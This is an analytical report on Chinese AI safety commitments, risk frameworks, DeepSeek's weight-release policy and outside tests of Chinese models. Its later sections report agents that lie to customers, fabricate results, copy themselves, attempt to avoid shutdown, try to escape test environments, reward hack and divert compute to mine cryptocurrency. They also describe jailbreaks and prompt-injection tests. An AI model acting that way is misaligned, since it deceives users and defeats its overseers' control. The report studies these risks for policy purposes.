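The wish to find markets for Chinese AI can't explain much about why China joined in 2023. China had little to sell when Wu went to Bletchley. ChatGPT sometimes did better than Baidu's chatbot even in Chinese, and DeepSeek didn't release R1 until more than a year later.

By 2026 diplomacy and sales were hard to separate. Visitors to WAIC that year signalled plans to buy 20.36 billion yuan ($3 billion) worth of products, 25 percent more than the year before, according to the Shanghai government. Some of that money would probably go to humanoid robots. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 the same week. Xi promised to open AI application centres with six groups of countries, including the African Union and the Arab League, and to give 30 countries access to a Chinese AI weather-warning system. Schaefer sees a rare opportunity for China to make other countries dependent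 on its technology, particularly while the United States offers no cheap open alternative.

Safety talk can help sales by reassuring buyers, but it can also hurt sales. Schaefer expects Beijing to demand more tests before release and to restrict what developers may publish. In October China introduced new controls on AI exports, though Concordia AI, in *AI Safety in China*, doesn't expect them to end open-weight releases. A government interested only in sales would have little use for export controls. But the controls may not come from worry about severe risks either. Arcesati had suggested in July that Beijing might be trying to stop valuable know-how from leaking abroad.

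WAICO could provide a better test. Its members are the customers Chinese developers most want to win, and few of them can test a frontier model themselves. If Beijing used the organisation to require dangerous-capability tests of every model Chinese companies supplied to members, and showed members the failures, it would risk those sales.

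## What Chinese developers have promised about severe risks

The Chinese government does not yet require developers to pass dangerous-capability tests before they release a model, so a Chinese company's handling of severe risks depends largely on its own promises. In 2024, companies made general promises to test their models and disclose the models' limitations. By December 2026, DeepSeek had published a document describing when it would keep a model's weights private, but the document disappeared from its website within a day.

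### The Seoul and Chinese commitments

Z.ai was the only Chinese developer among the 16 companies that signed the Seoul Commitments in May 2024. Singer says the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and thinks those companies' absence didn't necessarily show a lack of interest. In December, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, announced the Chinese Safety Commitments. Of the 17 companies that signed them, 16 had not signed in Seoul.

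The two texts are closest on testing, since both include a promise of red-teaming. But such a promise does not specify how hard testers must try or what they must look for. A Chinese company that understood "safety" as its regulators did in 2024 could have spent most of its effort on banned political content and believed it had kept its promise.

The Seoul and Chinese promises differ most on thresholds. Only the companies that signed in Seoul promised to set thresholds for severe risks and to say what they would do if a model reached one. A company that made only the Chinese promises could release a model after an alarming test result without breaking them.

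Both sets of signatories promised to be open with governments and the public about their models' capabilities and limitations, and to set up internal structures responsible for safety. Singer finds the Chinese text more thorough on the security of data and critical infrastructure. It also includes a line on safety measures for open-source projects, which matters more in China because so many of its developers publish weights.

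Both sets of promises are voluntary. Singer argues that the industry ministry's backing gives the Chinese ones extra weight, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities. That may be true, but their weight then depends on how much the ministry cares about each risk, and CAICT's later ranking suggests that loss of control was not a priority. The Seoul text is stronger, but it had also achieved little in China by October 2025.

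### How Chinese researchers define red lines

The Chinese Safety Commitments lacked thresholds, which the Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI supplied in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. They published the first version in 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. The framework, which is separate from the government's Governance Framework, takes a developer through six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the results, reducing the risks, and assigning responsibility for this work.

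*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), by the Shanghai AI Lab, explains how assessors look for red lines and yellow lines. In this framework, a red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to one. Assessors consider three things together: where people use the model (the deployment environment), who or what could cause the harm (the threat source), and what the model can do (the enabling capability).

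In a cyberattack that cuts off a region's electricity, the environment might be a power company whose control software is connected to the internet, the threat source a criminal gang, and the enabling capability a model's skill at finding a software flaw and writing a program to exploit it. If the power company disconnects its controls from the internet, or the gang can't get the model, this attack fails even though the model is as skilled as before. A red line therefore depends on more than a test score. The same model could be acceptable on a service that checks its users but unacceptable as a download.

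The results put a model in a green, yellow or red zone. A developer can release a green model with routine monitoring and a yellow one with stronger safeguards and tighter control over its use. For a red model, it should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk. The idea comes partly from American developers. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) presents yellow lines as an extension of existing safety policies such as Anthropic's. Models below the line would need only basic tests, while those above it would need much stricter ones.

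The framework is not a promise, since neither the laboratory nor the consultancy makes a widely used chatbot. It became more relevant to companies that do in November 2026, when Z.ai and Concordia AI published a companion for open-weight models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain that the usual safeguards for yellow models include checking users' identities, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring how customers use the model. A developer can do these things only while the model runs on computers the developer controls.

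Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to set lower limits for open models than for closed ones, and to judge an open model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from it. They add a fourth consideration, society's resilience, which includes its cyber defences and whether companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. A release goes too far when the danger exceeds what society can absorb. This is sensible in principle but hard to apply, because an open model reaches every country at once and some are much less resilient than others.

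The companion adopts the main framework's red lines for loss of control but omits it from its own list of risks, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. There is still reason to worry that it could, because a developer can shut down an agent that misbehaves on the developer's own computers but may never find out about one that misbehaves on a stranger's.

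Tse and colleagues also recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each consideration. This realistically reflects how many things affect the danger, but it means two competent teams could examine the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed a red line.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek posted a summary of its policy on the evening of 3 December. The company calls the policy an internal framework for assessing and managing its models' risks, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). The fullest account is Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which relies on copies that social media users saved.

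The policy covers four areas of risk. DeepSeek looks at whether a model could carry out large cyberattacks, and whether it would make chemical or biological weapons easier to design, obtain or use. The third area, harmful manipulation, includes deceiving or persuading large numbers of people and influencing a few people who make very important decisions. The fourth is loss of control, where DeepSeek considers whether a system's goals could drift until it escapes its operators' control.

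DeepSeek decides separately whether to publish a model's weights and whether to offer the model through its website or API. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that approval for the online service doesn't authorise a download. An online service can use additional software to filter out dangerous requests and answers, but people who download the weights don't get those filters. DeepSeek therefore promises to test every model it might publish, and to do so without the filters.

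That is a better test than trying the chatbot on DeepSeek's website, but it may not show the worst case. Even without the filters, a model will refuse some requests because its developer trained it to. An attacker can often undo this with a small amount of further training, called fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues think developers need to simulate such attacks before releasing a model openly. The published accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention no promise to do so.

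#### The three levels

DeepSeek assigns each model a level in each risk area by comparing it with other models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that a model's overall benchmark ranking doesn't determine its level.

A level 1 model is less capable in that area than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish it once it passes the ordinary safety assessments. A level 2 model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the frontier. Before publishing it, DeepSeek must analyse it against the company's red lines, reduce the risks, get approval from its new ethics committee and consider releasing the model in stages, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

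DeepSeek may not publish the weights of a level 3 model, which is one that matches or beats the frontier, unless the analysis shows a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and the company has recorded this internally.

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model called Heron and tests it without filters. In this invented example, a higher test score means the model is more able to cause harm.

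| Risk area | Best open model | Best closed model | Heron | Heron's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 70 | 2 |
| Chemical and biological | 50 | 70 | 45 | 1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 65 | 75 | 60 | 1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 55 | 57 | 3 |

Heron's results on weapons and manipulation wouldn't prevent DeepSeek from publishing its weights if it passes the ordinary assessments. Because of Heron's hacking ability, DeepSeek must do the red-line analysis and ask the committee for approval. If the loss-of-control tests showed that Heron sometimes copied itself to another computer to avoid a shutdown, and the analysts found little safety margin, DeepSeek couldn't publish the weights, even though Heron is behind the best closed models in the other three areas.

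The company could delay the release, publish a different version or limit the dangerous ability, according to Inc. Russia. It could also offer Heron through its own website if the separate assessment of that service went well.

Now suppose a competitor publishes an open model that scores 75 for cyberattacks, and an American company releases a closed one that scores 65 for loss of control. Heron then drops to level 1 for cyberattacks and level 2 for loss of control, although it is as dangerous as before.

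The reason for this design is that publishing Heron may not help attackers much if they can already download a better hacking model. Tse and colleagues likewise recommend the strictest checks for open models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter ones for models well below it. But they warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. Under DeepSeek's rule, one careless release by a competitor would reduce the checks on every later DeepSeek model that was weaker than the competitor's.

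The comparison also means that level 3, the part of the policy that made headlines, may rarely apply. Chinese models lag behind American ones, so by the time DeepSeek matches Mythos, American companies will probably offer something better, and DeepSeek's model would belong in level 2. A Chinese model could still reach the frontier in one area, but the committee's decisions about level 2 models are likely to matter more.

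#### The red lines and the ethics committee

DeepSeek modelled its red lines on version 2.0 of the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI framework. DeepSeek has five red lines across four risk areas, and the framework also has five sets, with separate ones for chemical and biological risks. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on the judgement of safety experts and on emerging international discussion. This fairly describes the state of the field, but it leaves the company a lot of freedom to decide what margin is sufficient.

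Most of the people who use that freedom will be DeepSeek's own staff. Yicai Global reports that the ethics committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts when necessary. Guancha adds that the committee reviews major changes to the policy and receives reports of risk assessments and serious incidents.

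This makes someone clearly responsible for the decision, which is better than a general promise to organise for safety. But the product team wants new products, and the founder, Liang Wenfeng, still appears to control the company. The committee would be more convincing if it had permanent outside members who could publish a dissent.

The levels also apply only to releases. DeepSeek promises to assess models at important points in training and to investigate any decline in their safety results, but no account of the policy describes a level at which it would stop training. This is a serious gap for loss of control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a rule about publishing weights wouldn't have stopped them.

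#### Why the document disappeared

Guancha noticed on 4 December that the policy was no longer on DeepSeek's website. There was no public explanation that day and no report that the policy had returned. DeepSeek might have withdrawn it to correct an error, because it was published too early, or because someone inside or outside the company objected. Only an objection would clearly be bad news, so it is too soon to treat the removal as a retreat.

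It is also unclear whether DeepSeek wrote the policy to meet European rules. The policy calls all four dangers "systemic risks", the European Union's term. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the EU's code requires companies to decide who is responsible for such risks. But no public statement links the policy to the code, and much of the policy has a closer precedent in China. DeepSeek's reasons for supporting open weights follow the opening page of the framework by Tse and colleagues almost point by point. Both texts also say that the question is usually how to release a model, not whether to release it.

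### What the other companies have done

DeepSeek's competitors have mostly announced measures for particular models. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes several announced in the weeks before DeepSeek published its policy. For years before that, few Chinese releases had come with a safety report.

Tencent published an 81-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for its new Hy4 model. The card included independent evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek had also paid an outside organisation to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba added new safeguards to its latest flagship model. Alibaba and Tencent have released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities, according to Actualno.

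Z.ai did something closer to what DeepSeek now promises for level 2. Citing the risk of misuse, it first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. It then opened access more widely, including through its API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues use this release as an example of good practice. Three of them work for Z.ai, so they are not neutral, but the order of the steps is sensible because it gave defenders time to prepare and would have let Z.ai keep the weights private if the partners had found something alarming.

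Z.ai's staged release is close to the kind of sacrifice that would support hopes for cooperation with China, although the company cited a general risk rather than a particular test result. Alibaba's decision to keep its most powerful model closed is weaker evidence, because laboratory heads have described the company's move towards closed models as a business decision.

The value of Moonshot's decision depends on how it reduced the model's abilities. According to Tse and colleagues, one of the most durable methods is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Models trained this way resist later fine-tuning much better than models given safeguards after training, and they do as well on unrelated tasks. The defence is still incomplete, because an attacker can supply the missing information in a request or let the model search for it.

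Methods that try to make a trained model forget are less reliable. Researchers have undone some of the best ones by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Harmful cyber skills are also particularly hard to separate from useful ones, because fixing a software flaw and exploiting it both require finding it. A developer that completely removed the ability to find flaws would make its model worse at ordinary programming, which many of its customers pay for.

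### The dispute over open weights

All these measures are meant to keep the benefits of open weights while avoiding the worst risks. People who want limits on open release point out that nobody can reverse it. If a company discovers that its closed model helps people make weapons, it can change the model for everyone that day, but people who have downloaded an open model can keep using the original version.

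The developer also can't see who is using the copies or cut off someone who uses them for crime. Even well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data had this effect. If many companies build products on the same open model, those products may all inherit the same flaw. Responsibility is also unsettled when someone modifies a model and causes harm with it.

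Supporters of open weights reply that secrecy has dangers too. Outside researchers can examine an open model's internal workings, check its developer's claims and look for faults that the developer missed or did not disclose. Some safety research is impossible without the weights. Local control keeps data private and lets security teams adapt a model to defend their networks without depending on an American or Chinese company. Speakers of languages that earn developers little money can improve a model for themselves.

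Both sides are right about these effects and disagree mainly about their size, which depends partly on how many dangerous people can use a frontier open model. The largest models need expensive computers and expert staff, so Tse and colleagues think the danger from changing them comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. But a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result, which a less skilled criminal can then use on rented computers or through someone else's service.

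Another question is whether open models help defenders faster than attackers. Defenders gain more if they get the model first, which is an argument for staged release. They gain less if they are slow to repair their systems, as hospitals and small companies often are. Defenders look worse off against biological weapons, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software update.

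The case for publishing weights is therefore strong for most models and gets weaker as they approach the frontier in hacking or biology. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models at or near the frontier to avoid burdening everyone else. DeepSeek's decision to judge each risk area separately is also a good one, because a low overall score should not make it easier to release a model that is mediocre at most things but excellent at designing pathogens.

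Inc. Russia notes that if DeepSeek stopped publishing its strongest models, customers who need to run a model on their own machines could turn to Alibaba, Moonshot or another supplier. A company that follows its safety policy could lose business to one that has none, which is a good argument for a common standard among Chinese developers.

### Which promises outsiders can check

Outsiders can check a promise about an open model much more easily than one about a committee. For example, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both have open weights, so researchers can compare how well they hack. They can then fine-tune the newer model without Moonshot's permission to see how easily the lost hacking ability returns.

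Testers can partly check DeepSeek's levels in the same way. Once DeepSeek publishes a model, they can compare it with the best open and closed models of the time and estimate its level in each risk area. If it belonged in level 3, they would know that DeepSeek was supposed to have found a sufficient safety margin. But DeepSeek keeps the record of that margin internal, so they couldn't tell whether the analysis was done carefully, or at all.

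Promises to withhold a model are harder to verify. When a company keeps its weights private, outsiders usually can't tell whether it feared misuse or wanted to sell access. They also can't test the model themselves, though independent evaluations like those in Tencent's system card help if the evaluators can choose their own tests and publish bad results.

The general promises of 2024 are the hardest to check. Outsiders can see whether a company has published a safety report, but not whether its red team was competent or its safety staff had any influence. Former employees may reveal this, as Tu Jinhao did when he said that competition had overshadowed safety at DeepSeek.

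DeepSeek could make its policy much easier to check by publishing each new model's level in all four areas and the test scores behind it. An outside evaluator could read the confidential red-line analysis and confirm that the margin exists. The company would also need to put the policy back on its website, because the public now has only saved copies.

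## What tests and disclosures show about Chinese models

Governments, researchers and rival companies have tested many Chinese models. The results are easy to misread because people use "unsafe" for three different problems. A company may publish too little about its tests. A model may have weak safeguards and help people who ask for something harmful. Or a model may have a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks.

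Publishing test results would fix the lack of disclosure but wouldn't by itself make any model safer. A developer can fix weak safeguards with better training and filters while it runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove those safeguards. If a model has a dangerous ability, the developer therefore has to remove it before releasing the weights or keep the weights private.

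### How rarely developers publish safety results

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reported that nine Chinese developers had published model-specific safety results for only 31 (3.6 percent) of the 857 models they released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Only nine of the 31 models had results available at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

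The press accounts don't explain the other 13 models. Their developers may have said something about safety that didn't meet the firm's standard for a result, but this is a guess.

According to the Arabic news site Arab48, the researchers collected 741 models meant for products and 116 research models, then searched the technical reports, launch notes and model cards (short documents that describe a model) for safety results. They counted numbers and substantive findings about harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or attempts to bypass safeguards, but not general statements. DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document that it evaluates its models for safety and attacks them in tests, but a reader can't connect that statement to any particular release.

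The 3.6 percent leaves out private tests, so it is a poor guide to how much testing Chinese companies do. Before offering most kinds of chatbot to the Chinese public, a company has to file a safety assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* reports that the assessment runs to more than 100 pages, that a company may have to put tens of thousands of questions to its model, and that there have been more than 6,000 filings. These filings imply a lot of private testing, but the tests are largely about banned content, so they don't show that companies privately test for severe risks.

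The count also gives a tiny model the same weight as a flagship. SemiAnalysis didn't apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions, so a company that released a model in eight sizes and published tests of only the largest would score one out of eight. The firm warned against using the percentages to rank companies, because developers name their versions and sizes differently. Some of the models also date from before ChatGPT, when few developers anywhere published such tests.

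SemiAnalysis also did not provide figures for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches, but a count of every American model since 2021, including small ones, might also produce a low percentage. The study therefore shows that disclosure is rare in China, but not how much rarer it is than in the United States.

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding avoids most of the problems above, since small models can't distort it and it concerns the risks that the international meetings are about.

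For 22 of the 31 models, the results came out only after launch, too late to affect the release of an open-weight model. DeepSeek published V3.2 in December 2025 with a system card that mentioned no pre-release safety tests, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out. The article said V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but outsiders couldn't tell whether DeepSeek had checked.

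Tencent published an 81-page system card for Hy4 after the period that SemiAnalysis studied, so disclosure has improved a little since then. A company that already runs these tests could publish the main results with little extra work, leaving out any details that would help an attacker.

### How well Chinese models can hack

Government tests make up for some of the missing disclosure. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published their first results a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights.

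*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model tries to write a program that exploits it and earns partial credit for progress. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, and GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released a month earlier, scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

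The second test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In earlier tests, the two most successful closed models completed it in six and seven of ten attempts.

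A single success shows that Kimi K3 can attack a small, badly defended network by itself if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. Real networks are often harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In late 2025, *AI Safety in China* described a Chinese test called PACEbench that included real defences, such as web application firewalls. None of the seven frontier models tested got past them, but those models are older than Kimi K3, so the result may no longer hold.

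American models hack better than Kimi K3, but that doesn't mean Kimi K3 is less dangerous. The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards. A criminal may therefore get more use from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that refuses to help.

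Moonshot later reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is the right kind of remedy, but it came too late for Kimi K3, whose weights were already public.

### Safeguards that depend on how someone asks

The most detailed public test of a Chinese model's safeguards is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). CAISI gave the model 30 requests for help with hacking, each with an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when testers used a jailbreak, which is wording meant to trick a model into complying. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involved writing real attack programs but included no stated criminal purpose.

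GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. This is evidence of weak safeguards but not of a dangerous ability, because CAISI graded how fully the model answered, not whether its answers were correct.

GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. The model also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that CAISI developed for each model, but not as long as closed American ones.

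CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the downloaded weights, but tested the American models' safeguards with their developers' filters in place. Z.ai's online service may have filters that CAISI did not test. The comparison therefore fairly reflects what an attacker can get, but it may be harder on Z.ai than a comparison of the companies' own services would be. GLM-5.2's results may still be too favourable, because CAISI left the model's safety training intact, and someone who runs the model privately can remove it.

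Filters on a company's website don't always work either. DeepSeek's own technical papers showed that jailbreaks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, published by the China Media Project. DeepSeek said an additional risk control system had solved the problem. But the jailbreak that produced anthrax instructions from DeepSeek-R1 in late 2025 worked on the company's own website and took about five minutes. By comparison, UK AISI had found that some models took up to seven hours to jailbreak.

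Chinese testers have found similar weaknesses. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT tested 15 coding models in 2025. When people without expertise tried to get attack code from the models, 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40 percent of the more advanced prompt attacks, and they resisted only 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

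CAICT tested nine models from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) notes that it kept most of the results anonymous. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model, which it didn't name, produced harmful output at three times its usual rate when testers tried to lure it into bad behaviour. Without names, customers can't tell which models are the worst and avoid them, though the developers may well have learned their own results and could still fix their models.

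For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. The round will be more useful if the results name the models that do badly, though a company that expects a bad result might not register.

In the same issue of ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding corrected his earlier conclusion that CAICT's safety benchmark had narrowed over time. He had overlooked the tests of coding models. His correction shows that CAICT didn't narrow its tests to hallucination alone, but it doesn't show whether CAICT still tests for power-seeking.

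### Why a single risk score is hard to interpret

The Beijing consultancy Concordia AI tries to track severe risks over time. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform gives models a Risk Index in each of four areas. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, an early report on the platform, found that the highest index in each area had risen within a year, by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control.

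OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low, stable indices in all four areas. The indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell, at least for cyberattacks. GPT and Claude models are among the most capable in the world, so the index must account for good safeguards as well as ability.

In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

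An increase that large deserves attention, but a developer or regulator can't decide how to respond from the index alone. The models may have become more capable or their safeguards may have become worse, and the new version of the index may also measure both differently. The separate scores for ability and safeguards are a better basis for decisions. If a model scores badly because it answers dangerous questions that it could learn to refuse, its developer should improve the training. But training it to refuse won't be enough once the weights are public if the bad score comes from the model becoming very good at biology.

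### Agents that deceive people and resist control

Tests of agents raise a different worry, that an agent can do harm its user never asked for. In October, Reuters examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models showed what experts called building blocks of a breakout. The agents deceived people, copied themselves, tried to avoid shutdown or got round the limits of a test environment. Reuters found no evidence that any Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*. Most cases came from controlled experiments, many of which researchers had designed to expose failures.

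The best figures on lying come from a March 2026 experiment in which researchers from Beihang University, Peking University and two other institutions had agents compete for simulated business contracts. The researchers told each agent what its product could do and what the customer wanted. At least one false claim appeared in 88 percent of sessions with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and with Moonshot's Kimi K2, and in 84 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The agents lied more when they could learn from earlier rounds.

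American models in the same experiment behaved similarly. In another study, researchers from the Shanghai AI Lab and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gave 11 agents tasks with broken tools and missing files. Both Chinese and American agents guessed at answers or made up results and files instead of admitting failure. These studies are good evidence that today's agents are unreliable, but they don't show that Chinese agents are worse than American ones.

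Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports less even results from a tracker that appeared in December. Leading models differed widely in how they behaved as agents, and open-weight models did worst. The tracker compared open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, but the finding is relevant to Chinese models because they make up most of the best open models.

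Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an American non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, told Reuters that the Chinese examples were the same warning signs that American laboratories were seeing, but in less capable systems. He didn't consider them particularly dangerous yet, but expected such behaviour to become harder to handle as agents improved. Wang Lihong, a deputy director of a bureau at China's internet regulator, sounded more alarmed in September, when she said that models' escapes from test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks". She didn't say whether she meant American or Chinese models.

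Teaching a model to refuse to help criminals would do little to prevent this kind of failure, because the person using the agent may have asked for something harmless. Whoever runs the agent has to limit what it can access and monitor what it does, and with an open-weight model that could be anyone with enough hardware.

### What the companies admit

Technical papers are one of the few public sources on what goes wrong inside Chinese companies. Colville reviewed this year's papers for his October article and found that the laboratories were all struggling with reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as its developers intended. In the best-known case, from 2016, the American company OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game. The agent learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same three targets, and it scored more points than human players without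 finishing the race.

The same habit is more serious in an agent with access to real computers. Moonshot has said that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems in early testing. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek have reported agents that searched for answers outside the test environment, and DeepSeek tightened its access controls in response. Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in a June paper that reward hacking is "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". If that is right, no developer can completely eliminate the problem through training, and containment will matter more.

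Colville reports that in late September Alibaba published a test of its Qwen 3.8 alongside American models and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 showed the strongest tendency to try to leave its test environment, but Qwen 3.8 also tried. Alibaba competes with Z.ai and didn't measure whether any attempt succeeded, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is more dangerous. Alibaba was still candid in publishing the result for its own model.

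The developers of ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, reported that it had diverted computing resources to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Security systems detected and stopped it, and The Straits Times reports no evidence that it spread to the wider internet.

Other companies have been more selective about what they disclose. MiniMax has written openly about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in its work on realistic chatbots, but hasn't said whether its agents tried to leave their test environments. Moonshot has described its trouble controlling its agent, but hasn't mentioned that the agent tends to go outside for answers. Colville considers DeepSeek the most forthcoming and MiniMax the most opaque. It would be unfair to treat DeepSeek's models as the most dangerous for disclosing more.

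Companies can also withdraw disclosures, as Z.ai did with its list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had identified. Companies often have good reason to keep a flaw secret until someone repairs it, but Z.ai had said that all the flaws on the list were already public. If so, removing the list protected few people, and outsiders lost a useful record of what the model could find. Colville takes the episode as a sign that even a company that wants to disclose information depends on the government's permission.

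### Outside grades for company practice

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on how they handle safety. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The panel included Zeng Yi and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. These are the grades for the Chinese and American companies, with the overall score on a scale that runs from 0 to 4.3:

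| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
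| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |

The three leading American companies are well ahead, but another American company, Elon Musk's xAI, did worse than the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba. The French company Mistral came last. No company got better than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of much more advanced AI.

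All three Chinese companies received failing grades for risk assessment, which includes dangerous-capability tests and outside testing before release. This agrees with SemiAnalysis's findings, but the two sources aren't fully independent because both depend heavily on what companies publish. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, but Z.ai did, which gave the graders more information about that company.

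The Chinese companies' best grades were for current harms. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, ahead of Meta and xAI. This area includes benchmark tests of the models, and the institute noted that Alibaba had done better on benchmarks than expected. It also covers privacy, watermarking and military use, so the grade only partly reflects how the models behave. But the gap with the American leaders was smaller here than in risk assessment, which suggests that the overall grades partly reflect missing documents and tests rather than just worse models.

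The reviewers said that Z.ai and Alibaba owed their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership. They described leaving safety entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". They also told all three Chinese companies to publish a full safety framework and set up a channel for whistleblowers.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) counts that release among the most significant safety moves by any Chinese developer, along with what it calls Z.ai's billion-dollar bet on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. A billion dollars would be about ten times Z.ai's 2025 revenue, which CAISI puts at $105 million, so the significance of the bet depends on how much Z.ai actually spends.

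DeepSeek received its F partly because it had not published a safety framework. Its December policy would address some of that criticism if the company put it back on its website. To improve its F for risk assessment, DeepSeek would have to publish results from dangerous-capability tests.

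## Whether Chinese, American and European rules can fit together

The European Union requires providers of the most capable models to test them, and California requires some developers to publish a summary of their findings. No Chinese law requires DeepSeek to run such tests or publish the results. However, China can keep a chatbot from the public until officials have checked it, which neither the European Union nor California can do.

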